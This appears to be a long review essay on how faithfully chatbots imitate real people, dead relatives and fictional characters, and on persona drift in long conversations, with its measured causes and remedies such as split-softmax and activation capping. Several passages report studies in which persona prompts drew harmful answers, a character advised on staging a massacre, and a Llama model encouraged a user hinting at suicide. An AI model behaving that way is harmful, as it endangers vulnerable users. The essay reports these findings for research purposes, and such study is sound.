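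*IMPersona* (2025) is a simpler test, in which people who know the target chat for three minutes and then decide whether they were talking to that person or to an AI. Fine-tuning combined with retrieved memories worked better than prompting. Even the best system passed as the target only 44.4% of the time, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. *TwinVoice* found that models did worse on real people's posts and private chats than on characters from novels. The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, so they were probably in the models' training data.

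Real people also behave differently depending on whom they are talking to. An early version of the system that drew only on the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. Another that drew only on his messages from Tinder, a dating app, was aggressively flirty. Neither version was simply false, since he had written all the messages. The maker of such a chatbot has to decide which manner it should imitate, much as the maker of a Holmes chatbot has to choose a novel. Pooling every message, as the final system did, risks producing a mixture that none of his friends would recognize.

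### Chatbots of the dead

After a person dies, nobody can ask them whether a chatbot's reply is right, so the judges are usually the people who miss them. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 bereaved people reacted to chatbots of a relative or friend. Hulick reported on the study in Science News that July, in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (2026).

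Each participant described the dead person's character and way of talking, and GPT-4 wrote replies from the description. A researcher relayed the messages and lightly edited the replies. In one conversation of about 20 minutes, the chatbot spoke as the dead person. In another, it spoke about them in the third person, but some participants still addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa".

Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than about whether it was accurate. One said that the first-person version gave her the closure she had badly needed. Another participant's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. He remembered thinking, "Okay, that's not him anymore." A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment, from a chatbot of her grandmother, but the other Spanish phrases put her off.

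Comfort is poor evidence that a chatbot resembles the dead person, because a kind reply can comfort a mourner no matter who it is supposed to come from. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. A default assistant might well ask any grieving person the same thing. Researchers could measure how much the comfort depends on the likeness by comparing it with the comfort from a chatbot built on a description of a stranger, but doing this without telling the mourners would be cruel.

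A chatbot can also resemble someone without comforting the user. One woman found the third-person version more like her grandmother than the first-person one, because her grandmother used to talk at her and never really had a conversation, a manner she recognised but didn't miss. Perhaps hardly anybody would want to use a faithful chatbot of a cold or critical parent.

Discomfort is more informative. The stepson knew how his stepfather greeted people, so his objection identifies a definite mistake in speech style. Mourners seem good at noticing a wrong word, but they may have no way to check a plausible memory. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a case from a Fudan University study of 26 people who had used such chatbots for at least a month. A woman showed a chatbot of her grandmother a photograph, and it replied that the day had been windy and "I told you to wear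 your scarf". The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm mnemonic distortion, according to the same article. The distortion also undermines any later test of the chatbot. If the woman comes to remember the scarf, the chatbot's reply will match her memory, which may be the only thing left to check the reply against.

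If a mourner feels better after a single conversation, it is reasonable to say that accuracy hardly matters, and an invented scarf may do no harm. But a maker who defends the chatbot as a source of comfort shouldn't also tell customers that they are hearing from their grandmother. Several participants in the study by Manning and colleagues worried that they or others might come to depend on the chatbot, and a single session can't show whether they would.

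### Whose consent a twin needs

Unlike Holmes, Anna can object to a chatbot based on her, but only if she finds out about it. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their system needed no model training or special hardware, only an archive of messages, a personality test and a written self-description. A motivated person could build something similar without permission and use it for fraud. The researchers suggest a procedure like the one for copyright complaints, which would let people demand removal of unauthorised copies of themselves. For someone who has died, the clearest permission is one they gave while alive, and a family's wish to hear from them again is not the same as that permission.

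Anna's agreement wouldn't be enough, because other people wrote to her. In the imitation study, the lead author had sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. The conversations involved 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to help build a copy of him. He kept the raw messages on his own device, removed names and filtered out sensitive conversations by hand. Someone watched every session for leaks, and the team destroyed the processed messages at the end.

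Such precautions can make a twin less accurate, since without the names of Anna's friends it can't talk about them as she would. But being faithful to her also requires some discretion. Anna tells her sister things she would never tell her employer, so a twin that draws on all her messages and repeats them to anyone differs from her in an important way. Conversation tests that set the topic and ban personal questions are unlikely to detect this difference.

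In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Critics objected mainly on behalf of the people the user exchanges messages with, who receive no notice and can't opt out. Wellyanto and colleagues think that messaging platforms should handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and withdraw access later. They acknowledge that not everyone in a ten-year-old archive can still be asked for permission. The lead author's own messages included confidences from close friends who have since died.

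## How characters change over long conversations

A chatbot playing Holmes might dismiss the rival detective Dupin at the start of a conversation and praise him two hours later. This counts against premise 4 only if it is persona drift, a change in the character that neither the persona nor the events of the conversation call for. Things other than drift can look much the same to a user.

Forgetting is a loss of information. If the user mentions being a doctor and Holmes later asks what they do for a living, the message may have dropped out of the context window, but Holmes can still be as sharp and vain as ever. A lapse is one out-of-character reply, followed by replies that are in character again. Since replies vary by chance, a tester has to ask several questions at the same point in the conversation before calling a change drift. Development is a change that events justify. If the user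 reads out a story in which Dupin solves a case that has baffled Holmes, it would be faithful for Holmes to pay Dupin a grudging compliment.

### When a character ought to change

A chatbot can also be unfaithful to a character by failing to change as the character does. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a stale-state failure in *PHASE-Tree*. Their example is Chandler Bing from the sitcom *Friends*, who starts out joking about commitment and ends up a trusting husband. A chatbot that makes the old jokes in a scene from his marriage has his voice but portrays him as he was years earlier.

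Their system (from a different team than ReverieMem) came out in August 2026 and keeps a record of the character in four layers:

| Layer | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, gender, backstory | Never |
| Persona | Personality, speaking style, habits, relationships, job | Between episodes, given enough evidence |
| Session | What the character has just learned, promised or changed their mind about | During a scene |
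| Moment | Current emotion and what caused it | Freely |

After each episode, a model proposes changes to the persona layer. For personality, speaking style and habits, the software accepts a change only if three conditions hold together:

- enough episodes contain evidence for it
- enough of the events are highly significant
- enough episodes have passed since the last change to the same entry.

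A change of personality or speaking style needs evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six highly significant events. For changes to relationships, jobs and hobbies, one decisive event can be enough.

This suggests a rough way to tell development from drift. One evening's conversation could justify Holmes trusting the user, but hardly his becoming modest. However, Tang and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and the values suit long-running series. Ebenezer Scrooge becomes generous overnight in *A Christmas Carol*, so the rule would classify the book's central change as drift. Whether a change is justified still depends on what the source text supports.

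To test the system, Tang and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write characters' next lines in scenes from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*. A model judge scored the lines out of 5:

| What the model received | Fits the character | Fits the scene |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary profile, rewritten by a model | 2.99 | 3.47 |
| A layered profile that never changes | 2.90 | 3.33 |
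| The same, with the persona layer updated between episodes | 2.89 | 3.36 |
| The same, with the session and moment layers too | 3.00 | 3.70 |

Updating the persona layer, which should reflect changes such as Chandler's marriage, made almost no difference. Nearly all the benefit came from tracking the current scene, and most of that benefit was in how well the character's lines fitted the dialogue. PHASE-Tree is therefore more useful for describing what character development is than as evidence that updating a profile produces it.

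### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured whether characters change when nothing in the conversation gives them a reason to. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models on eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001*.

They used two kinds of conversation. One was an interview about the character, with questions about childhood, hobbies and favourite books. The other consisted of requests that real users had made to chatbots, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each had 102 user messages, which the researchers chose in advance. The test then worked like this:

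1. Each model held the whole conversation as the character, and again without a persona.
2. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to after the last.
3. They attached a test question to each cut, as if the user had asked it next, and collected the reply.

The replies never became part of the conversation, so the researchers could ask the same question after 0, 11 or 102 rounds without one test affecting the next. This also took much less computing than holding a new conversation for every question.

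A model judge rated the replies within the conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character. When users set tasks, the ratings were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. Some of this contrast may come from the messages, since an interview question gives Gaston a chance to boast and a request for shortbread doesn't. The attached questions about the character's life and expertise were the same in both kinds of conversation. Replies to these questions got worse over time in both kinds, with no significant difference between the two.

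The characters became more like the default assistant, which is the model without a persona. Their answers to personality questions moved away from the characters' known traits and towards the default's. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished the two at the start, such as "Magnificent" in Gaston's replies and "As an AI" in the default's. The character's patterns became rarer and the default's more common. By the last round, 41% fewer patterns distinguished the two.

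Forgetting can't explain this, because the persona was still in the context window. The longest conversation used about 110,000 of the 262,000 tokens available to its model, and the one that came closest to filling its model's window used 96,000 of 131,000. So premise 2 can hold while premise 4 fails. The model still has the description of Gaston but acts on it less and less. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones.

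In WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs, 99.99% of conversations are shorter than a hundred rounds, so for most users the drop by round 7 matters more than what happens at round 100.

### Side effects on tasks and refusals

Playing a character makes a model worse at other things. At the start of a conversation, the characters did worse than the default assistant on general instructions, such as converting a decimal number to binary. During interviews they gradually caught up, but only because they were becoming more like the default. When users set tasks, the quality of their answers rose at first and then fell, as it also did for the model without a persona. (The judge is least reliable here. It agreed with a human rater barely more often than chance, partly because both answers were often equally good.)

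The characters were also less accurate in most rounds on a stricter test with rules a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Their accuracy on this test fluctuated during interviews and declined during tasks, though most of the changes were too small to rule out chance.

This trade-off can make a persona's failure hard to notice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe a tutor designed to teach by asking questions, as Socrates did. If it drifts into explaining things, its answers may be correct and its pupils may even prefer them, but it no longer follows the persona its maker designed.

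The characters' refusals also changed over the conversations. The researchers used a set of 450 requests that includes harmful ones and harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill (stop) a Python script. At first, the characters refused fewer of the harmful requests than the default assistant did, and more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, until their refusal rate was close to the default assistant's. Refusals of harmless requests fell during tasks but rose during interviews. For example, when Gemma 3 27B played the witch Mary Sibley, it first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused, "even for a fictional TV show".

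The judge counted only explicit refusals, which isn't quite the same as measuring safety. When Michael Scott, the hapless manager from *The Office*, was asked how to snipe a politician, he took "snipe" to mean exposing people and talked about that. He didn't refuse, but he gave no help with shooting a politician. Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, refused to give out Minnie Mouse's address because she was "not some Disney character's personal assistant". This counts as refusing a harmless request, but it also fits her character very well.

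If a chatbot playing a villain refuses harmful requests more often as the conversation goes on because it is drifting out of character, then a fix that keeps it in character could also keep it as willing to answer those requests as it was at the start. Makers may therefore have to choose between fidelity to the character and caution.

### Steady self-descriptions and fading behaviour

A tester who relies on a character's description of itself could easily miss drift. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured self-description and behaviour separately, using a standard psychological questionnaire with one form for the person and another for an observer. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. They chose ADHD because it departs from the typical behaviour in a model's training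 data, which makes a slide towards average or socially pleasing answers easier to see.

Each model talked for 18 turns to a partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the form about itself. Three model judges filled in the observer's form based on the conversation so far, without seeing the persona. Both forms are scored from 0 to 36, and higher scores mean more symptoms.

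| Persona | Self-description, turn 6 | Turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-descriptions hardly changed, but the observers' scores for the high and moderate personas fell. The size of the drop varied a lot between models. For the high persona, it was 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude.

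The last row of the table is at least as strong a reason to doubt self-description. A model with no persona rated itself at about 15, nearly as high as the moderate persona, although observers saw almost no symptoms in it. A tester relying only on the questionnaire could barely tell the two apart.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues consider other explanations for the fading. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms had less chance to show, or the bland partner may have drawn out less behaviour. The judges may have rated longer texts differently, since by turn 18 they were reading the whole conversation so far. Five psychologists agreed closely with the judges, but on 20 short accounts of a working day, not on these conversations.

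A follow-up study, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), addresses the worry about longer texts by having judges rate only the latest four messages at each point in 28-message conversations. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, still drifted from their personas, even when the researchers reminded them of those personas along the way.

A model asked about its persona can answer from the description in its prompt. Consistent answers are therefore good evidence that the model still has that information, but poor evidence that it is still acting on it. A tester who wants to know whether a Holmes chatbot is still observant should give it a scene with details to notice, rather than ask it.

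Simply comparing a character's answers over time has a different problem. *SPASM* (2026) repeats questions about a persona's concerns, emotions and motives during a conversation and converts each answer into an embedding. It then calculates

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the current answer and the answer before the conversation.

This measures any change of meaning, so a character who had good reason to become worried would score as drifting.

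### Drift in the default assistant

The fictional characters faded towards the default assistant, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *CONTEXTECHO* that the assistant itself often isn't stable. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with Claude Code and Codex, two tools in which a model does programming work for a user. The researchers copied a session's context at a chosen point, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy.

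A model judge scored answers to questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" It gave 3 points for a typical assistant's reply, such as saying it has no personal preferences, and 0 for a plain personal answer. In the control condition, one model said it had no preferences, but after hours of real work it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

A long context might change a model's replies whatever it contained. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after filler, meaningless text with the same length and number of turns:

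drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

In one session with 1,242 user messages, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly negative for three models. One of these was Claude Opus 4.1, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little of the assistant's usual reserve left to lose.

The figure of 17 models is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a single session. A Claude model had produced that session, so most of the others were continuing a different model's work. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was about 0.17 with the main judge and 0.04 with five judges combined. The judges agreed more on how the models rank for drift than on how far they drift. The gap also varies widely among newer models, at 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude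 Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. It is also debatable whether an assistant that names a favourite language has done anything wrong. The study shows that long sessions can change an assistant's manner, but the size of the change depends heavily on the model and the judge.

In the coding sessions, drift often came early and then stayed at roughly the same level, whereas *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes drift as a gradual movement away from the personality that the developer specified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly from the first third to the last. It also didn't reliably change when the software condensed the older part of a session. If persona chatbots behave similarly, restarting Holmes every two hours would achieve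 little, because he may have changed in the first few minutes.

### A reminder and its placebo

Ding and colleagues also tried inserting one short reminder before the question. The reminder says the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and shows how to answer a request for a computer command in a single line. With the reminder, nearly all the models scored close to 3.

To find out whether the content mattered, the researchers compared it with placebos, exchanges of the same shape about something else, such as converting kilometres to metres. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5:

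| What the researchers inserted | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| A placebo (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the reminder's improvement, so part of that improvement comes from any brief, orderly interruption. In a separate test of strict output formats, a placebo worked about as well as the reminder. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82% of the time with neither, 89% with the placebo and 90% with the reminder.

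The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret because the reminder contains answers to the test questions. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one question asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. Similarly, a maker who tells a Holmes chatbot that it despises Dupin and then asks it about Dupin learns very little about whether the rest of the character has survived. The reminder also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more reserved than it had been without any drift, with a score of 3 compared with an average of 1.47 after filler.

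### Why ANIMASK's interviews stayed steady

Two differences in method may explain why the steady interview scores in the ANIMASK replays seem to contradict these findings. Zhang and colleagues supplied the persona again in every prompt, whereas in the hundred-round conversations the description stayed at the top and tens of thousands of tokens followed it. The ANIMASK interviews also asked about knowledge, relationships and traits stated in the persona, and the ADHD personas gave steady answers to that kind of question too.

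Interviews can sometimes detect drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took their personality questions from *INCHARACTER*, and the answers moved towards the default. Their conversations were much longer than the ADHD conversations, and many of their models were smaller. Their short character descriptions also left more to inference. Gaston's description covers his conceit, for example, but not how organised he is, whereas the ADHD personas were based on lists of symptoms. Self-descriptions may stay consistent longest when the model can take the answer almost directly from the prompt.

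The ADHD study shows that a persona can fade in behaviour while its self-description stays the same. Steady interviews alone therefore can't rule out fading personas as the reason the ANIMASK stories stalled, although Zhang and colleagues use them that way. A better check would be to compare how often characters made in-character decisions early and late in each replay.

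## Why characters drift and what keeps them stable

Forgetting can't always explain drift, and researchers have proposed other causes. The character card may lose influence as more text follows it, or the model may infer who is speaking from its own recent replies and the user's tone. Conversations may tend towards certain end states, and the model's internal activity may move towards or away from that of the default assistant. More than one of these could be true at once.

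### Attention to the opening instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind ChatHaruhi, gave an early explanation of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or to play a certain character. At each of eight rounds, they swapped the partner's message for a test question. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by how confidently it could identify the language as French. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its instruction as the rounds went on.

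The proposed cause is a part of the model called an attention head, of which it has many. For each new token, a head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with more weight contribute more to what the head passes on. The researchers measured

π = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens.

If a head spread its attention evenly, π would equal the prompt's share of the text. A 100-token prompt would get half the attention in a text of 200 tokens and a tenth in a text of 1,000, with π falling at every new token. In the head that the paper plots, from a smaller Llama 2 model, π instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

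Li and colleagues explain these steps geometrically. In a simplified version of the network, the tokens the model writes stay within the narrow range of directions that the prompt's tokens already occupy, so they hardly dilute the prompt. A user's words can point in new directions, which widens the range and makes the prompt a smaller part of it.

Their correction, split-softmax, raises π to a power k between 0 and 1:

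new π = π^k.

The software scales the prompt's weights up to reach this figure and scales the others down so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%. Each of its tokens then has five times the weight, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight.

The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages, and the other exaggerates the prompt's effect, much like the method that made villains more faithful. Exaggeration worked very well in the first round but wore off. When split-softmax and repetition reduced the model's general knowledge by similar amounts, split-softmax did better early in the conversation and repetition did better later. With all three methods, a stronger correction meant a bigger loss of knowledge.

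The study shows that attention to the prompt and how closely the model follows it decline together, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove one causes the other. The success of split-softmax doesn't prove it either, because extra attention to the prompt might help even if something else caused the drift. Llama 2 is also very old, and the smaller version could process only 4,096 tokens at once.

Fading attention would explain why fictional characters become more like the default assistant, since that is what remains when the card loses its influence. It doesn't explain why the default assistant drifts too, or why real coding sessions changed it more than filler of the same length, as Ding and colleagues found. Leins and colleagues still found drift when they reminded models of their personas during the conversation, even though a reminder puts the description back among the most recent text.

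### The conversation as evidence about the speaker

A model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. If those replies sound like a tactful assistant, the next one is likely to come from a tactful assistant too. The persona selection model applies Bayes' rule to training, and the same rule can illustrate this effect. Suppose the text so far suggests a 90% chance that the speaker is Holmes and a 10% chance that it is the assistant, and that the assistant is twice as likely as Holmes to write a tactful reply. One such reply lowers the chance of Holmes to 82%, three to 53%, and five to 22%.

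These invented numbers illustrate how small lapses could build up. The same process can keep a character stable, because every scathing reply is further evidence that the speaker is Holmes.

The other speaker's words may have a similar effect. In the Llama 2 conversations, the model also gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. A model told to speak French could therefore become more joyful because its partner had been told to be joyful. Li and colleagues removed the partner's instruction in another test and concluded that the instruction hadn't caused the original drift, so the partner's influence seems to be an additional effect.

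A more extreme form of drift is echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. In *SPASM*, a model playing a client seeks advice from another model, and a client that echoes may start giving advice instead. When the models used an ordinary chat history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The paper suggests three causes but doesn't test them separately: confusing labels for who said what, training in which models rarely play the user, and feedback between the two models.

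Most of this evidence concerns the conversation partner's words, and less of it concerns the model's own. A direct test would take a conversation in which Holmes has drifted out of character, replace his last ten replies with ones that are more in character, and leave the user's messages unchanged. If he then dismissed Dupin again, his original replies would have been at least partly responsible for the drift.

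Even if they were, this would better explain how drift grows than how it starts. Holmes is in character at the beginning, so his first replies should strengthen the character. The first lapse must have another cause. It could be chance, the influence of the assistant's training, or a request for something like a shortbread recipe, which gives Holmes little room to sound different from the assistant.

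### Where conversations settle

If each reply shapes the next, a long conversation might end in a predictable state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026) tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one model supported a statement and the other opposed it. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic to reduce the topic's influence.

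When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together and then separated, with each model's conversations moving toward a different region. The same happened when the speakers had no assigned sides, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The researchers call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states that physical systems settle into.

The paper's main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model, it divides the average squared distance between that model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The paper treats any score above 1 as separation, but two identical clouds of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models with a score were below that. The plots and the differences in behaviour are more persuasive. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku often commented on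 the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner more and agreed less.

When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the place where the other tended to end up. The researchers measured

pull = distance moved towards the partner's usual endpoint ÷ distance between the two usual endpoints.

A pull of 0 means the partner did not draw the model closer, and a pull of 1 means the model moved all the way to the partner. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation more, while GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering. The models also moved a long way in other directions, so their partners' pull explains only part of the change.

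Models in this study didn't always keep to the side they were assigned. Some GPT models that had to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. An assigned side is only the nearest thing to a persona here, and the paper didn't test fuller characters. Still, someone who wants a cold and dismissive Holmes might want to avoid a model that tends to flatter.

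An attractor describes where a conversation goes without explaining why it goes there. The paper recounts an earlier case from Anthropic, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, which would make the attractor a result of the feedback described above. The debates also stopped at turn 20, so it is unclear whether the models would have stayed where they were, and a human user might change the subject long before then.

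### A direction for the default assistant

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and worked as follows:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each.
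2. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. That made 1,200 answers per role.
3. A model judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers dropped those in which it hadn't.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers for each role.
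5. They did the same for the default assistant.

The direction they wanted is the difference between two averages:

axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across fully played roles.

To place a reply on the axis, they took its average activations, h, and calculated

position = h · v,

where v is the axis scaled to a length of 1. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. Imagine a model with only two activations, which average (6, 2) for the assistant and (2, 2) for the roles. The difference is (4, 0), so v is (1, 0). A reply with activations (5, 9) has a position of 5, close to the assistant, and a reply with (2.5, 1) has a position of 2.5, close to the roles. The second number has no effect because the assistant and the roles don't differ on it.

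The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most, and it was similar to this axis. The default assistant lay near one end, along with consultants and reviewers, and ghosts and bards lay near the other. The order of the roles was much the same in all three models.

Pushing the models' activations along the axis changed who they claimed to be, so a model's position on the axis is not just a by-product of its role. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. When it played a debugger, the same kind of push made it introduce itself as Alex Carter, and a stronger one made it claim to "pray to the god of the code".

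### Which conversations move the model

To study drift, the researchers gave the models no persona and had other models play the users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. When helping with coding and writing, the models stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far from it. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

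The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Certain messages tended to draw the model away from the assistant:

- demands that it reflect on its own nature
- painful confidences
- requests for writing in a particular voice.

Technical questions, editing and requests for checklists kept the character close to its original persona. Much of the drift may therefore be a response to conversations becoming more intimate, rather than a gradual loss of control. The two are hard to separate completely, since the latest message depends on what came before.

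This could help explain why the default assistant drifts away from its usual manner while fictional characters drift towards it. Practical requests may make any speaker more like the assistant. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a user tells Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. The broker starts far from the assistant and answers unethical questions consistently. After several requests for explanations and practical advice, Qwen is back in the assistant's range and refuses to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. This is only one conversation, but it resembles what happened to Gaston, whose character faded faster when users set him tasks.

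Moving away from the assistant doesn't bring a model closer to Holmes, however. A user who spends two hours describing a bad week at work may push the model towards a devoted confidant, who resembles neither the assistant nor Holmes. A single axis can show that the model has become less like the assistant, but not which character it has become more like.

### Holding the activations in place

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a correction called activation capping. While the model is writing, the software changes its activations by the rule

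new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position it allows. If the position is already above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the software adds just enough of the assistant's direction to bring it up to τ. In the example with two activations and τ = 5, a reply at (2.5, 1) moves to (5, 1). A reply at (6, 1) stays where it is.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of all recorded positions, close to the assistant's average, and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tested 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to elicit a harmful answer. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Overall, it did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly.

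The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so other tests might show a smaller benefit or some loss. Without capping, prompts of this kind succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave about three in ten successful.

Capping also helped in conversations where nobody tried to provoke harm. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and then hinted at suicide, and Llama encouraged them. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

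Capping holds the model to the assistant, which is a problem for anyone making characters. Since τ is close to the assistant's average, capping would move a ghost or a bard a long way toward it. Capped Qwen still played the broker, but it either refused to give unethical advice or suggested legal alternatives. That is a success in a safety test, but it would soften a villain in a novel. Lu and colleagues didn't test fidelity to a character. Watson might lose very little, because he is already patient and helpful, but Voldemort could lose most of his defining traits.

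Someone with access to a model's activations could instead find a direction for Holmes and keep the model close to it. Maiya and colleagues tested similar steering, but it made the replies less coherent. Capping might do less damage because it acts only when a reply strays too far. It would still need a direction specific to Holmes, which could be much harder to find than one for sarcasm.

### What each remedy holds constant

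The remedies keep different things in place, and most of the studies tested assigned personas:

| Remedy | What it keeps in place | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the persona | The description, close to the latest message | Assigned instructions, including characters |
| Split-softmax | More attention on the description | Assigned instructions, including characters |
| Activation capping | A minimum closeness to the assistant | The default assistant, and personas meant to cause harm |
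| Managed memory with a fixed canon | The character's basic facts and rules | Assigned original characters |
| Relabelled history | Who said what | Assigned personas |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Assigned personas of real officials |

Repeating the character description is the easiest method to try, because anyone who controls the prompt can do it. But it takes up part of the context window and works only if the model follows the description when it appears again. Ding and colleagues' reminder worked on the default assistant, so it is only weak evidence that a similar reminder would keep a chatbot in character as Holmes.

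Managed memory is meant to keep a character's history accurate as the conversation grows. The system in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, November 2026) starts with a canon for each character, containing its identity, core traits, relationship boundaries and the rules of its world. The software can't change the canon, which overrides any memory that contradicts it. The memories, the standing instructions and the rules for choosing what goes into each prompt can change.

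A model looks for faults in test conversations, proposes small repairs and keeps those that improve the character in further tests. It also revises its own repair methods. If a character ignores an earlier quarrel, for example, rewriting its personality would not help if the system failed to store or retrieve the quarrel, or if the model playing the character had the memory but didn't use it.

Li and Wu tested 50 original characters on five models, with two 100-round conversations for each combination. With the new system, the share of bad replies fell from 14.00% to 4.94%. In 600 blind comparisons, people preferred the new system 294 times and the old one 119 times, and had no preference in the rest. The improvement is large, but it comes from a company's internal test with simulated users. Bad replies also included repetitive ones and ones that made the user's decisions for them. The results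 don't show how much the canon contributed or whether replies got worse as a conversation went on, so we can't conclude that the system reduces drift.

*SPASM*, from April 2026, changes only the labels in the conversation history. Chat software usually marks each message as from the user or the assistant, which can confuse a model that is playing a client. *SPASM* instead stores the speakers' identities, then shows each model the conversation with its own messages marked "self" and the other speaker's marked "partner".

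The researchers compared the two kinds of history using 50 personas, with three conversations of up to 20 messages for each. Drift fell in all nine comparisons (three models and three kinds of question), but only by 0.006 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2, and one of the reductions could easily be chance. Human annotators found no echoing with the new labels, but a model judge still reported it in 3% to 24% of conversations, so the result depends partly on whether the humans or the model judged better. An ordinary chat between one person and one character has less of this confusion to remove, but the method could help when several characters share a scene.

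Fine-tuning may reduce drift too. In November 2025, Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained three large open models to play real judges, school board members and councillors, using transcripts of public meetings. The models then simulated whole meetings. A classifier tried to identify which official each utterance belonged to, and the researchers calculated

drift = accuracy in the last tenth of the meeting − accuracy in the first tenth.

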